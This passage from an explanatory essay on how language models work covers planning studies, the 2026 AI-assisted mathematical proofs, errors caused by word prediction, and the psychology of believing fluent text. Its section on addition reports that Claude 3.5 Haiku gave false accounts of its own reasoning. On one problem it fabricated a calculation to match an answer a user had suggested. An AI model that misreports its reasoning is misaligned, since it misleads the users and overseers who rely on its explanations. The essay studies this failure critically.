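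The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the others, or the model may not always choose an ending in advance. Anthropic's summary says that Claude will plan "many words ahead", but the distance in this example was seven words. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes more narrowly that planning across a single line is evidence against the view that a next-token predictor can look only one token ahead.

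The program still picks one token at a time, but the calculation for each later token can use the activations from the line break.

### Planning in other models

Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku study because Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues therefore devised a simpler test in *What's the plan?* (2026) for 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. After a line about "a bird's wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the difference added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

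To test whether the earlier words set up the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word had the intended rhyme more often than chance. In a similar test with questions, steering a model from the answer "eye" towards "heart" made it more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal.

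Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter standard, under which an internal representation counts as planning only if it causes both the later word and the words that lead up to it. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, and suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. They found little such preparation in couplets. They could steer the larger models to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

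Ma and Rui's results explain part of the disagreement. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63 percent of attempts. The others kept relying on the last word of the first line to find a rhyme. A model can do that by looking back at "fright" when it needs a rhyme, without having chosen "night" in advance. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, and that in the other models they had to steer at the last word of the first line. Successful steering at that word doesn't show that those models had picked an ending, although it also changed the words before the rhyme, which is harder to explain by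 looking back.

Anthropic repeated the "rabbit" experiment on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe activations in English and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the edited description back into activations, and injected the difference into the model. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The change worked about half the time. The descriptions sometimes include false details, so the altered poem is better evidence than the description.

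There is much less evidence of planning over longer stretches of text. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,000 stories by four open models. They could use the models' activations to predict the type of event, such as a change in a relationship, better than chance up to at least four events ahead. But a program that sees only the story so far can also make such predictions, and predictions from the activations were reliably better only for the very next event.

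Models that write out their reasoning don't seem to work out the answer in advance either. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. Until a model had counted the last digit, the accuracy of a probe's prediction of its final answer was close to chance. After that, the probe was more than 90 percent accurate. On easier questions, the activations sometimes contained a rough indication of the answer from the start. Together, these studies support the view that some models plan a phrase or a line of verse ahead on some tasks. They don't show that a model plans a whole essay or argument before it starts.

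### Adding one way and explaining another

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two paths at once. One path estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

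The last-digit feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises, such as in a list of academic references where the model had to give the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and since 6 plus 9 is 15, it should end in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. The model had evidently learned a component it could use wherever that sum was required, not just the answers to familiar questions.

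The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schools teach. But when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that didn't give it a description of the method.

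On a harder problem, the model's explanation was more misleading. The researchers asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, and told it that a person had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its written reasoning to reach that one. When they asked for the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it got 8 whatever answer they suggested.

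A fluent account of a model's own reasoning can therefore be false even when its answer is right. How often this happens is less clear. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found, across 18 models, that a model's explanation of one answer helped to predict how it would answer an altered version of the question. The explanation helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even a stronger model. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate self-description can develop without any training in it, but much later in training than the behaviour it describes.

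These findings fit the addition example, because predicting a model's answers is different from describing how it gets them. Someone who believed that Haiku carried the 1 would correctly predict its answers to other sums but be wrong about its method.

### What these methods can't show

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The imitation network doesn't match the original exactly, and it doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw on. The examples show that certain processes occur in Haiku, but not how common they are.

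The work is also slow. According to Anthropic, in 2025 it took people a few hours to understand the calculation for a prompt of tens of words, while a current model may write thousands of words of reasoning. Most of the other planning studies used open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. In several of them, planning tended to increase with model size, so larger models may plan more, but that is an extrapolation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

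The experiments count against the claim that a language model keeps track only of which words go together, if that means something like a keyboard's table of word pairs. Whether the model understands what it writes still depends on how one defines meaning. Bender and Koller would require a link between the feature and the actual place, which the Texas experiment does not show. Someone who thinks meaning lies largely in how concepts combine could count the same experiment as evidence of understanding, since replacing Texas with California led the model to the right capital.

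## What language models can do, and where word prediction still shows

Language models can do difficult things, although many people who call them "autocomplete" mean that they can't. In 2026, language models settled mathematical problems that experts had worked on for decades, and there is no general theoretical reason to think they can only do easy tasks. But being trained to predict words still affects which tasks they get wrong.

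### What a next-token predictor can learn in principle

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, asked whether language models are merely "glorified" autocomplete. He proved that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently, as long as its training text contains the right worked steps. A function is any rule that turns an input into an output, such as multiplying two numbers or putting a list of names in alphabetical order.

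The predictor in the proof is linear. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks the token with the highest total. If it has to answer immediately, it can do very little. For example, it can't compute "exclusive or", which takes two digits, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No set of weights gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

Writing down one intermediate step solves this. Suppose the predictor first writes a token that is 1 only if both inputs are 1, which it can do by checking whether they add up to 2. It can then use that token along with the two inputs to compute the next one. It adds the inputs and subtracts twice the token it just wrote. The result is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, which is correct every time.

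Malach's proof applies the same idea to whole programs. Any efficient program has an equivalent circuit of simple gates, each of which computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. A linear predictor can compute one gate's output with each token it writes, so a longer calculation takes more tokens.

Worked steps also make the function easier to learn. When a model trains on worked solutions, its predictions are compared with a correct token at every step, so it can learn the steps one by one, whereas a model that trains only on questions and final answers has to learn the steps without examples of them.

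Malach tested this by training a fairly simple network to multiply four-digit numbers. The training data covered three-quarters of all possible pairs, with the long multiplication written out in full. The network couldn't have memorised the answers for the remaining pairs, yet it got 96.9 percent exactly right on 1,000 of them. GPT-3.5, a much more general model without this special training, got 1.2 percent.

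He also trained a linear predictor on short children's stories. Given the opening "Alice was tired, so", it wrote that she decided to take a nap, put a blanket on the ground and started to cry. The grammar is fine, but Alice has no reason to cry. A very simple predictor can evidently write fluent sentences long before it can write a sensible story.

The theorem describes what a predictor could learn from ideal text and doesn't establish what any real model has learned from the web. Somebody has to supply the steps in that text, which Malach acknowledges can be expensive or even impossible. Nobody can write out the solution to an unsolved problem for a model to train on, though a model might combine steps it learned from solved problems.

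### A simple task that standard training fails to teach

Critics of next-token prediction often argue that small errors add up. If a model has a 1 percent chance of error at each token, an answer of 200 tokens has only about a 13 percent chance of being entirely correct. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) consider this argument inconclusive, because a system can check its work and go back. The more basic problem they identified is that standard training sometimes fails to produce an accurate predictor in the first place.

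Their task uses a map shaped like a star, with several paths of equal length leading out from a centre. Each point has a random number as its name. The model gets a shuffled list of all the connections between neighbouring points, along with the names of the centre and the endpoint of one path. It has to write out the path from the centre to that endpoint. An easy way to do this is to start at the endpoint, trace the only route back to the centre, and write that route in reverse.

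Standard training leads the network away from this method. When the network learns to predict a point on the path, it is given all the correct earlier points. To predict the fourth point, for example, it only has to find the third in the list of connections and copy its neighbour. Only the first point after the centre requires knowing where a path ends. Once the network has learned to copy neighbours, it can learn route-finding only from that first point, and predicting it correctly requires doing the whole backwards search without writing any of it down.

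Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on up to 200,000 maps, until the networks fitted the training examples perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, the networks did no better than picking a path at random, which is right about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first point, the networks nearly always followed the path from that point to its end, even if it led to the wrong place. This happened with both transformers and Mamba, a different network design.

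The researchers then reversed the answers, so that the networks had to write the path from the endpoint to the centre. Each token then required only a simple lookup, and even networks with no previous training learned the task. In another experiment, the researchers hid the correct earlier points during training, which forced the networks to work out the whole path from the map. This was too hard for the networks in most cases, but they succeeded on some of the easier maps.

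This failure is compatible with Malach's theorem, which applies when the training text contains the necessary steps before the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the path-finding examples begin with the answer and leave out the backwards search it depends on. Together, the two results suggest that what a predictor can learn depends heavily on what its training text contains and in what order.

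Post-training can also avoid this trap. When a model practises on problems with checkable answers, it continues from its own earlier tokens rather than from a supplied correct solution, so it can't earn the reward by copying the solution's next step. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the word "rabbit" before it began a line of verse, which shows that models can learn to look ahead on some tasks.

### The unit distance problem

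In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős scaled the grid in a way that does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. His conjectured maximum is *n*<sup>1+*o*(1)</sup>, where *o*(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

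In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's proof gives an arrangement of *n* points with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a positive number that stays the same as *n* grows. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances. According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose reasoning system, not one built for mathematics, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

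The model couldn't have copied the disproof of the unit distance conjecture from its training text, because nobody had found one. Most experts believed the conjecture, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), so much of what mathematicians had written would have suggested it was true.

That paper is also part of the reason to trust the result. The nine mathematicians who wrote it worked through the proof and published a shorter version that they had verified themselves. They found the original valid but more complicated than it needed to be. For example, the model used many prime numbers at a point where Sawin saw that one was enough.

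Other researchers translated the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, people write a statement and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes establishes the statement, so nobody has to read the proof to be sure. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof. This version takes two older theorems as given, and the researchers compared the wording of both with the original sources by hand.

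The mathematicians disagreed somewhat about what the proof shows about the model. Timothy Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He had first misheard the news, thinking the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof would have seemed to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. He added that he wasn't claiming this had happened.

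Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here the first hint might be "look for a counterexample", and a later one might be to generalise Erdős's grid. He suspects the full list would be fairly short. Thomas Bloom, another of the authors, explains that people still missed the proof because finding it would have required a mathematician to spend a long time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know a specialised branch of number theory well. The model had broad knowledge and kept going where a person might have given up. Arul Shankar, also an author, goes further and credits current models with "original ingenious ideas".

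Even on Gowers's more cautious account, the model connected two fields of mathematics in a way that people had missed for almost 80 years. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a token predictor can only have shallow abilities.

### The Jacobian conjecture

Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches or squashes space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, you can undo the rule within a small enough region around that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, you can undo the rule as a whole.

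Alpöge's counterexample turns three numbers into three others:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)<sup>3</sup>*z* + *y*<sup>2</sup>(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)<sup>2</sup>*z* + 3*xy*<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*<sup>2</sup>*y* − *x*<sup>3</sup>*z* )

According to *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026), the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes tedious but simple calculus to confirm. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from the output alone which input produced it. Anyone can check this with school arithmetic. For example, the last number in the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second input, and it is 0 for the first because every term contains *x*, which is 0.

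The example is much easier to check than to find. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero, while a general polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example. The conjecture is still open for rules with two numbers.

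In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example with Isabelle, another program for verifying proofs. They note that Alpöge's announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the formula. On who deserves the credit, Cook thinks Claude no more solved the problem than a piece of chalk would have. That view doesn't limit what people can do with the tool.

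### The Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a model's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. The equations predict experiments extremely well, but mathematicians wanted to know whether they define a consistent theory without approximations. The model proved that they do.

The ordinary-language version of this proof is 1,147 pages long, so hardly anyone could have accepted it because it read well. OpenAI said the model had produced this version by September 9, in an announcement quoted by the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. Because the proof was so long and complex, the company waited to release the result until a Lean version was complete.

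OpenAI also asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. They checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. In November they said they were satisfied, though "we do not claim to fully understand" the long written proof. The written proof was later published as well, Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

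Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its statement, but people still have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. The existence of Yang–Mills theory is one part of a prize problem, and the five physicists judged that the model had dealt with that part. Woit disagrees in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The official description of the problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results about the theory, and Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of that kind. He objects to what OpenAI said the theorem means, but doesn't identify an error in the proof.

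A written explanation can also differ from the code that is supposed to verify it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to another prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't match the paper, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Checking the code therefore didn't show that the paper's proof was correct. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have come up with two different proofs.

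The Yang–Mills result was a long proof, not a counterexample that a computer could have found by luck, though it built on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who believes that "if there had been ten Balabans", people would have finished the work by the 1990s. The ability to keep working through very long arguments seems to have mattered here too.

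These results show what models can do at their best, not how often they succeed. A laboratory with a reliable way to check proofs can have a model make many attempts and discard the failures. Someone who asks a chatbot a question about history or medicine usually gets one answer and has no such way to check it.

### Errors that come from prediction

The "autocomplete" description is more useful for explaining some of the mistakes models make. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict web text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. ("Autoregression" is the technical term for predicting each token from the ones before it.)

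One test used a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 places to hide spoilers. To decode such a message, you move each letter back 13 places, which works equally well for any message.

GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It decoded only 13 percent correctly when the answer was an improbable string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

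McCoy and colleagues explain this with a rule from probability theory. The best guess depends on how well each possible answer fits the input and how common that answer is to begin with. If the model could work out every letter with certainty, only one answer would fit, and it wouldn't matter how common it was. Because its decoding is somewhat uncertain, several answers remain possible, and the model leans towards the most common one. This makes it more accurate when the true message is ordinary, but less accurate when the message is unusual.

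GPT-4 also did worse on uncommon versions of the same task. When each letter of a sentence was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, it correctly decoded the sentence as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, which is less than a hundredth as common online, it decoded the same sentence as the equally fluent but wrong "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

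The same thing happened with arithmetic. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, it correctly answered 622.4. That calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears often on the web. When they asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that unusual tasks and answers are harder for these models, not that they are impossible. They mostly asked the models for answers without intermediate steps, and Malach's simple predictors also do badly when they have to answer that way.

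In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) later tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. It did much better on the uncommon tasks. For example, it formed acronyms almost perfectly from the second letters of words as well as from the first. However, its accuracy at decoding the cipher still ranged from 92 percent for the most probable sentences to 47 percent for the least probable.

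Other signs of the old pattern were less obvious. The model was about equally accurate at forming acronyms from first letters and from second letters, but it used far more tokens for second letters. It also seemed equally good at sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when the researchers made the task harder by using only words that began with "i", it did substantially better at alphabetical order.

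These percentages describe models from 2023 and 2024, and current models may fail at different rates. McCoy and colleagues suggest that systems could avoid the problem by running code for such tasks. A short program that shifts letters works as well on nonsense as on ordinary text. Without such help, a model's tendency to produce ordinary text could still cause errors when somebody wants an exact copy of an unusual name or an oddly worded quotation.

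### Uneven ability

A language model can do excellently on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same. In people, one skill is often a good guide to similar skills. For example, someone who can decode a message whose letters have been shifted 13 places in the alphabet can also decode one with a shift of 12. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that inferring one skill from another in this way often fails for AI.

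One of her examples is a school problem about Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The answer is 190. Researchers at Apple added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't change the total. In 2025 they reported that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant additions. Those models are now old, so the example is better evidence of a type of mistake than of how often current models make it.

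Mitchell also warns that high test scores can be misleading. A model may have seen the questions during training. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training text ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. A network that was good at identifying cancerous skin lesions in photographs relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, because doctors often included one when photographing malignant lesions.

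The mathematical results of 2026 avoid these two problems, because no model could have memorised a proof that didn't yet exist, and a proof that passes the check can't be right by accident in the way a diagnosis can. But they don't remove Mitchell's larger worry, because success at mathematics, where a computer can check every step, is weak evidence about success at work where nobody can say exactly what a correct answer is.

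She attributes the unevenness partly to the way models learn. People explore the world with their bodies and care about what happens to them, while a language model learns by predicting text. This difference may explain why models' mistakes seem so unlike human ones, but it doesn't show where to expect them. McCoy and colleagues' narrower account is more useful for that, since it predicts that models will have trouble with rare tasks and improbable answers.

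Cook came across another kind of unevenness while writing about the Jacobian conjecture. A couple of days after Alpöge found a counterexample with help from one Claude model, Cook asked another whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that the premise "isn't quite right", because nobody had found one and the problem was still open. It offered to look into it if Cook had a source. The answer was clear and polite, and it would have been correct a week earlier, but the model's training text presumably ended before the discovery.

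## Why readers take fluent writing for true writing

Claude's mistaken answer to Cook about the Jacobian conjecture was as well written as a correct one would have been. Readers often take good writing as a sign that the writer is right, which is somewhat reasonable because people who explain a subject clearly often know it. But a language model writes nearly everything well, including its mistakes.

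### Fluent text, easy reading, confidence and authority

"Fluent" can describe a text or a reader's experience of it. A fluent text is smooth, well formed and well organised. Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to take in, which also depends on the reader and the circumstances. Schwarz (2023) points out that people may find a statement more believable when something unrelated to its content makes it easier to process.

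Confident wording and marks of authority are different again. Confident wording includes words like "certainly" and flat statements without qualification. Marks of authority include citations, technical terms and academic titles. Each of these can occur without the others:

- A graceful letter explains that the train might leave at nine, though the writer isn't sure. The ink is pale yellow on white paper. The text is fluent, but it is hard to read, hesitant and free of any claim to expertise.
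- A note on the fridge reads "milk gone maybe??" The family takes it in at a glance, although it is neither well written nor confident and cites nobody.
- A barely legible scrawl reads "him definitely done it no doubt". Only the wording is confident.
- A student's rough notes read "nephropathy effect?? HbA1c possibly, unclear (Lee 2019)". They contain technical terms and a citation, but they are clumsy, unsure and hard to follow.

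Chatbot answers often combine all four. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that models mimic experts through citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing, which can lead users to mistake polish for reliability. Most of the psychological experiments studied processing fluency in single sentences rather than essays, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

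### Colours and rhymes

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the hard-to-read ones about as often as chance.

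The effect was small. Psychologists often measure an effect with *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, and in this experiment it was 0.13. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the easier condition would be higher than a random score from the harder one only about 54 percent of the time.

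Even that small effect may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but didn't judge them any truer. When they combined their results with earlier published studies, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

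Another experiment bears more directly on good writing because it changed the words. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found in 2000 that people thought "Birds of a feather flock together" more likely to be true than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". The two sayings mean the same thing, but only the first rhymes. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) cite this experiment as evidence that people use ease as a cue to truth, whatever its source. They add that people seem unable to distinguish between ease that comes from past experience and ease that comes from how a text looks.

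### Repetition

Psychologists have much more evidence that repetition makes statements seem true. In a 1977 experiment, Hasher and colleagues had people rate forty statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). One true statement was "Lithium is the lightest of all metals." A false one dated the founding of the People's Republic of China to 1947, two years too early. In a later session, the participants rated twenty of the same statements and twenty new ones, and gave the repeated statements higher ratings.

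People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have heard it before, even when they don't recognise it. This suggests that they are responding only to how easily they process the statement, rather than remembering it and taking that as confirmation. In a 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues, people heard statements in a man's voice and a woman's. The researchers told them that everything one of the voices said was false. Later, people were still more likely to judge those statements true than ones they had never heard.

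Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies of whether repeating a statement makes it seem truer. They estimated an effect size (*d*) of about 0.4 when people rated the same statement before and after repetition, and about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) updated this with 182 studies of 31,184 people in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. Small studies that found no effect seemed to be missing from the literature, so they corrected for this and got 0.37 on a nearly identical measure.

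The size of the effect depended on what people were doing when they first saw a statement. It was 0.47 if they were just reading and 0.10 if they were judging whether the statement was true. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference, which suggests that asking yourself whether a particular claim is true helps more than knowing that some claims are false.

Repetition doesn't overwhelm people's judgement. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles on how accurately people judge news, with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news, with a *d* of 1.12, about three times the size of the repetition effect. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different materials, and many of the repetition studies used statements that few people could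 judge from what they knew. People who ask a chatbot a question often can't judge the answer from what they know either.

A person who reads one chatbot answer hasn't seen its claims repeatedly, so these results apply only if repetition makes statements more believable by making them easier to process. Ye and colleagues describe another explanation, in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. If those links account for most of the effect, smooth wording would make a sentence about an unfamiliar subject more believable by a smaller amount than repetition would.

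### Learning what ease means

People can learn to take ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) first showed people obviously true and obviously false statements, using colour contrast to make some easier to read than others. For one group, the true statements, such as "A day has 24 h", were easy to read and the false ones, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold", were hard. For another group, the true statements were hard to read and the false ones were easy. Everyone then judged obscure claims. The first group was more likely to believe the claims that were easy to read, and the second group was more likely to believe the ones that were hard to read.

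In a further experiment, people learned to associate easy-to-read colours with false statements. They then judged statements that were easy to process because they had seen them before, and tended to think these were false. Unkelbach concluded that people normally associate ease with truth because the two usually go together in their experience.

*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015), a later study, found less transfer. The association between ease and truth was harder to reverse when people trained with repeated statements than with colours, and a reversal learned from colours didn't carry over to repetition. People may therefore learn to distrust one kind of ease and still be influenced by another.

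How readers interpret ease also depends on the question they are answering. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* found that repetition could make information seem more fake as well as more true. This fits Unkelbach's account better than the idea that ease feels good and so makes people approve of whatever they are reading.

Contrast may matter too. According to *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations*, some earlier experiments found that statements that were easier to process seemed truer only when people also saw harder ones. Aktepe and Heck looked for an effect of sudden changes in ease and found none, so the question isn't settled. If contrast matters, a chatbot's prose should influence people most when they compare it with something clumsier, such as a badly written forum post, and least when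 they read only chatbot answers.

### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1970, three researchers had an actor lecture to psychiatrists and psychologists on mathematical game theory and the education of physicians. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on the application of mathematics to human behaviour. According to Open Culture's *The Dr. Fox Lecture* (2011), the actor had appeared in *Batman* and received his script the day before the lecture.

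In *The Dr. Fox Effect*, Knight (1977) describes a lecture that an actor delivered with warmth and humour. Knight calls the lecture and its question period complete nonsense, full of contradictions and references to unrelated topics. Three audiences, 55 people in all, gave more favourable responses than unfavourable ones, and nobody realised that the lecture was a hoax.

The original questionnaire is weak evidence that the audience thought they had learned something. They answered questions about whether Fox seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and stimulated their thinking. One commenter on *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the experiment, pointed out that someone could honestly answer yes to most of these questions after hearing nonsense, and that nobody had asked the audience whether they understood the lecture.

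*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) describes a replication with the original video of the Doctor Fox lecture, in which several groups again rated the lecture highly. But the students said they had enjoyed it, not that they had learned from it. So the lecture shows that a polished performance can win good ratings and hide a lack of expertise, but not that audiences believe they have learned something.

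It is also unclear which part of the hoax had the most effect, since Fox had a grand title, spoke with confidence and was entertaining. A follow-up experiment by Williams and Ware in 1976 varied the content and the delivery separately. Students gave lower ratings to lectures with little content when the delivery was dull, but when it was lively, according to Knight, their ratings no longer reflected how much the lecture covered or how much they had learned. This may be the more worrying result for readers of chatbots, because it suggests polish can make people less sensitive to differences in substance.

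### Why relying on fluency can be reasonable

Reber and Unkelbach defend using fluency as a cue to truth. They borrow the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if the person doesn't know why the process works. They count a process as reliable if it is right more often than chance, which is 50 percent for a true-or-false question.

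Judging truth by fluency has been compared to guessing which of two cities is larger. In one study, German students, many of whom had heard of San Diego but not San Antonio, were better than American students at saying which had more people. The Germans chose the city they recognised, which works because large cities get more news coverage. People also know when to ignore this cue. They don't assume Chernobyl is a large city, because they know it is famous for its nuclear accident.

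For fluency, the argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach consider how likely a statement is to be true, given that it is fluent. They include only statements a person has encountered before, and assume that encountering a false statement makes it just as fluent as encountering a true one. The probability that a fluent statement is true is then the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. If most of those statements are true, a fluent statement is more likely to be true than false.

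How often people are right also depends on how consistently they use the cue. In an earlier experiment, 71 students judged about 60 percent of the statements they had seen before to be true. Suppose 90 percent of such statements are true. Out of 100, the students would correctly accept 54 and reject 4, making them right 58 percent of the time, while someone who accepted all 100 would be right 90 percent of the time.

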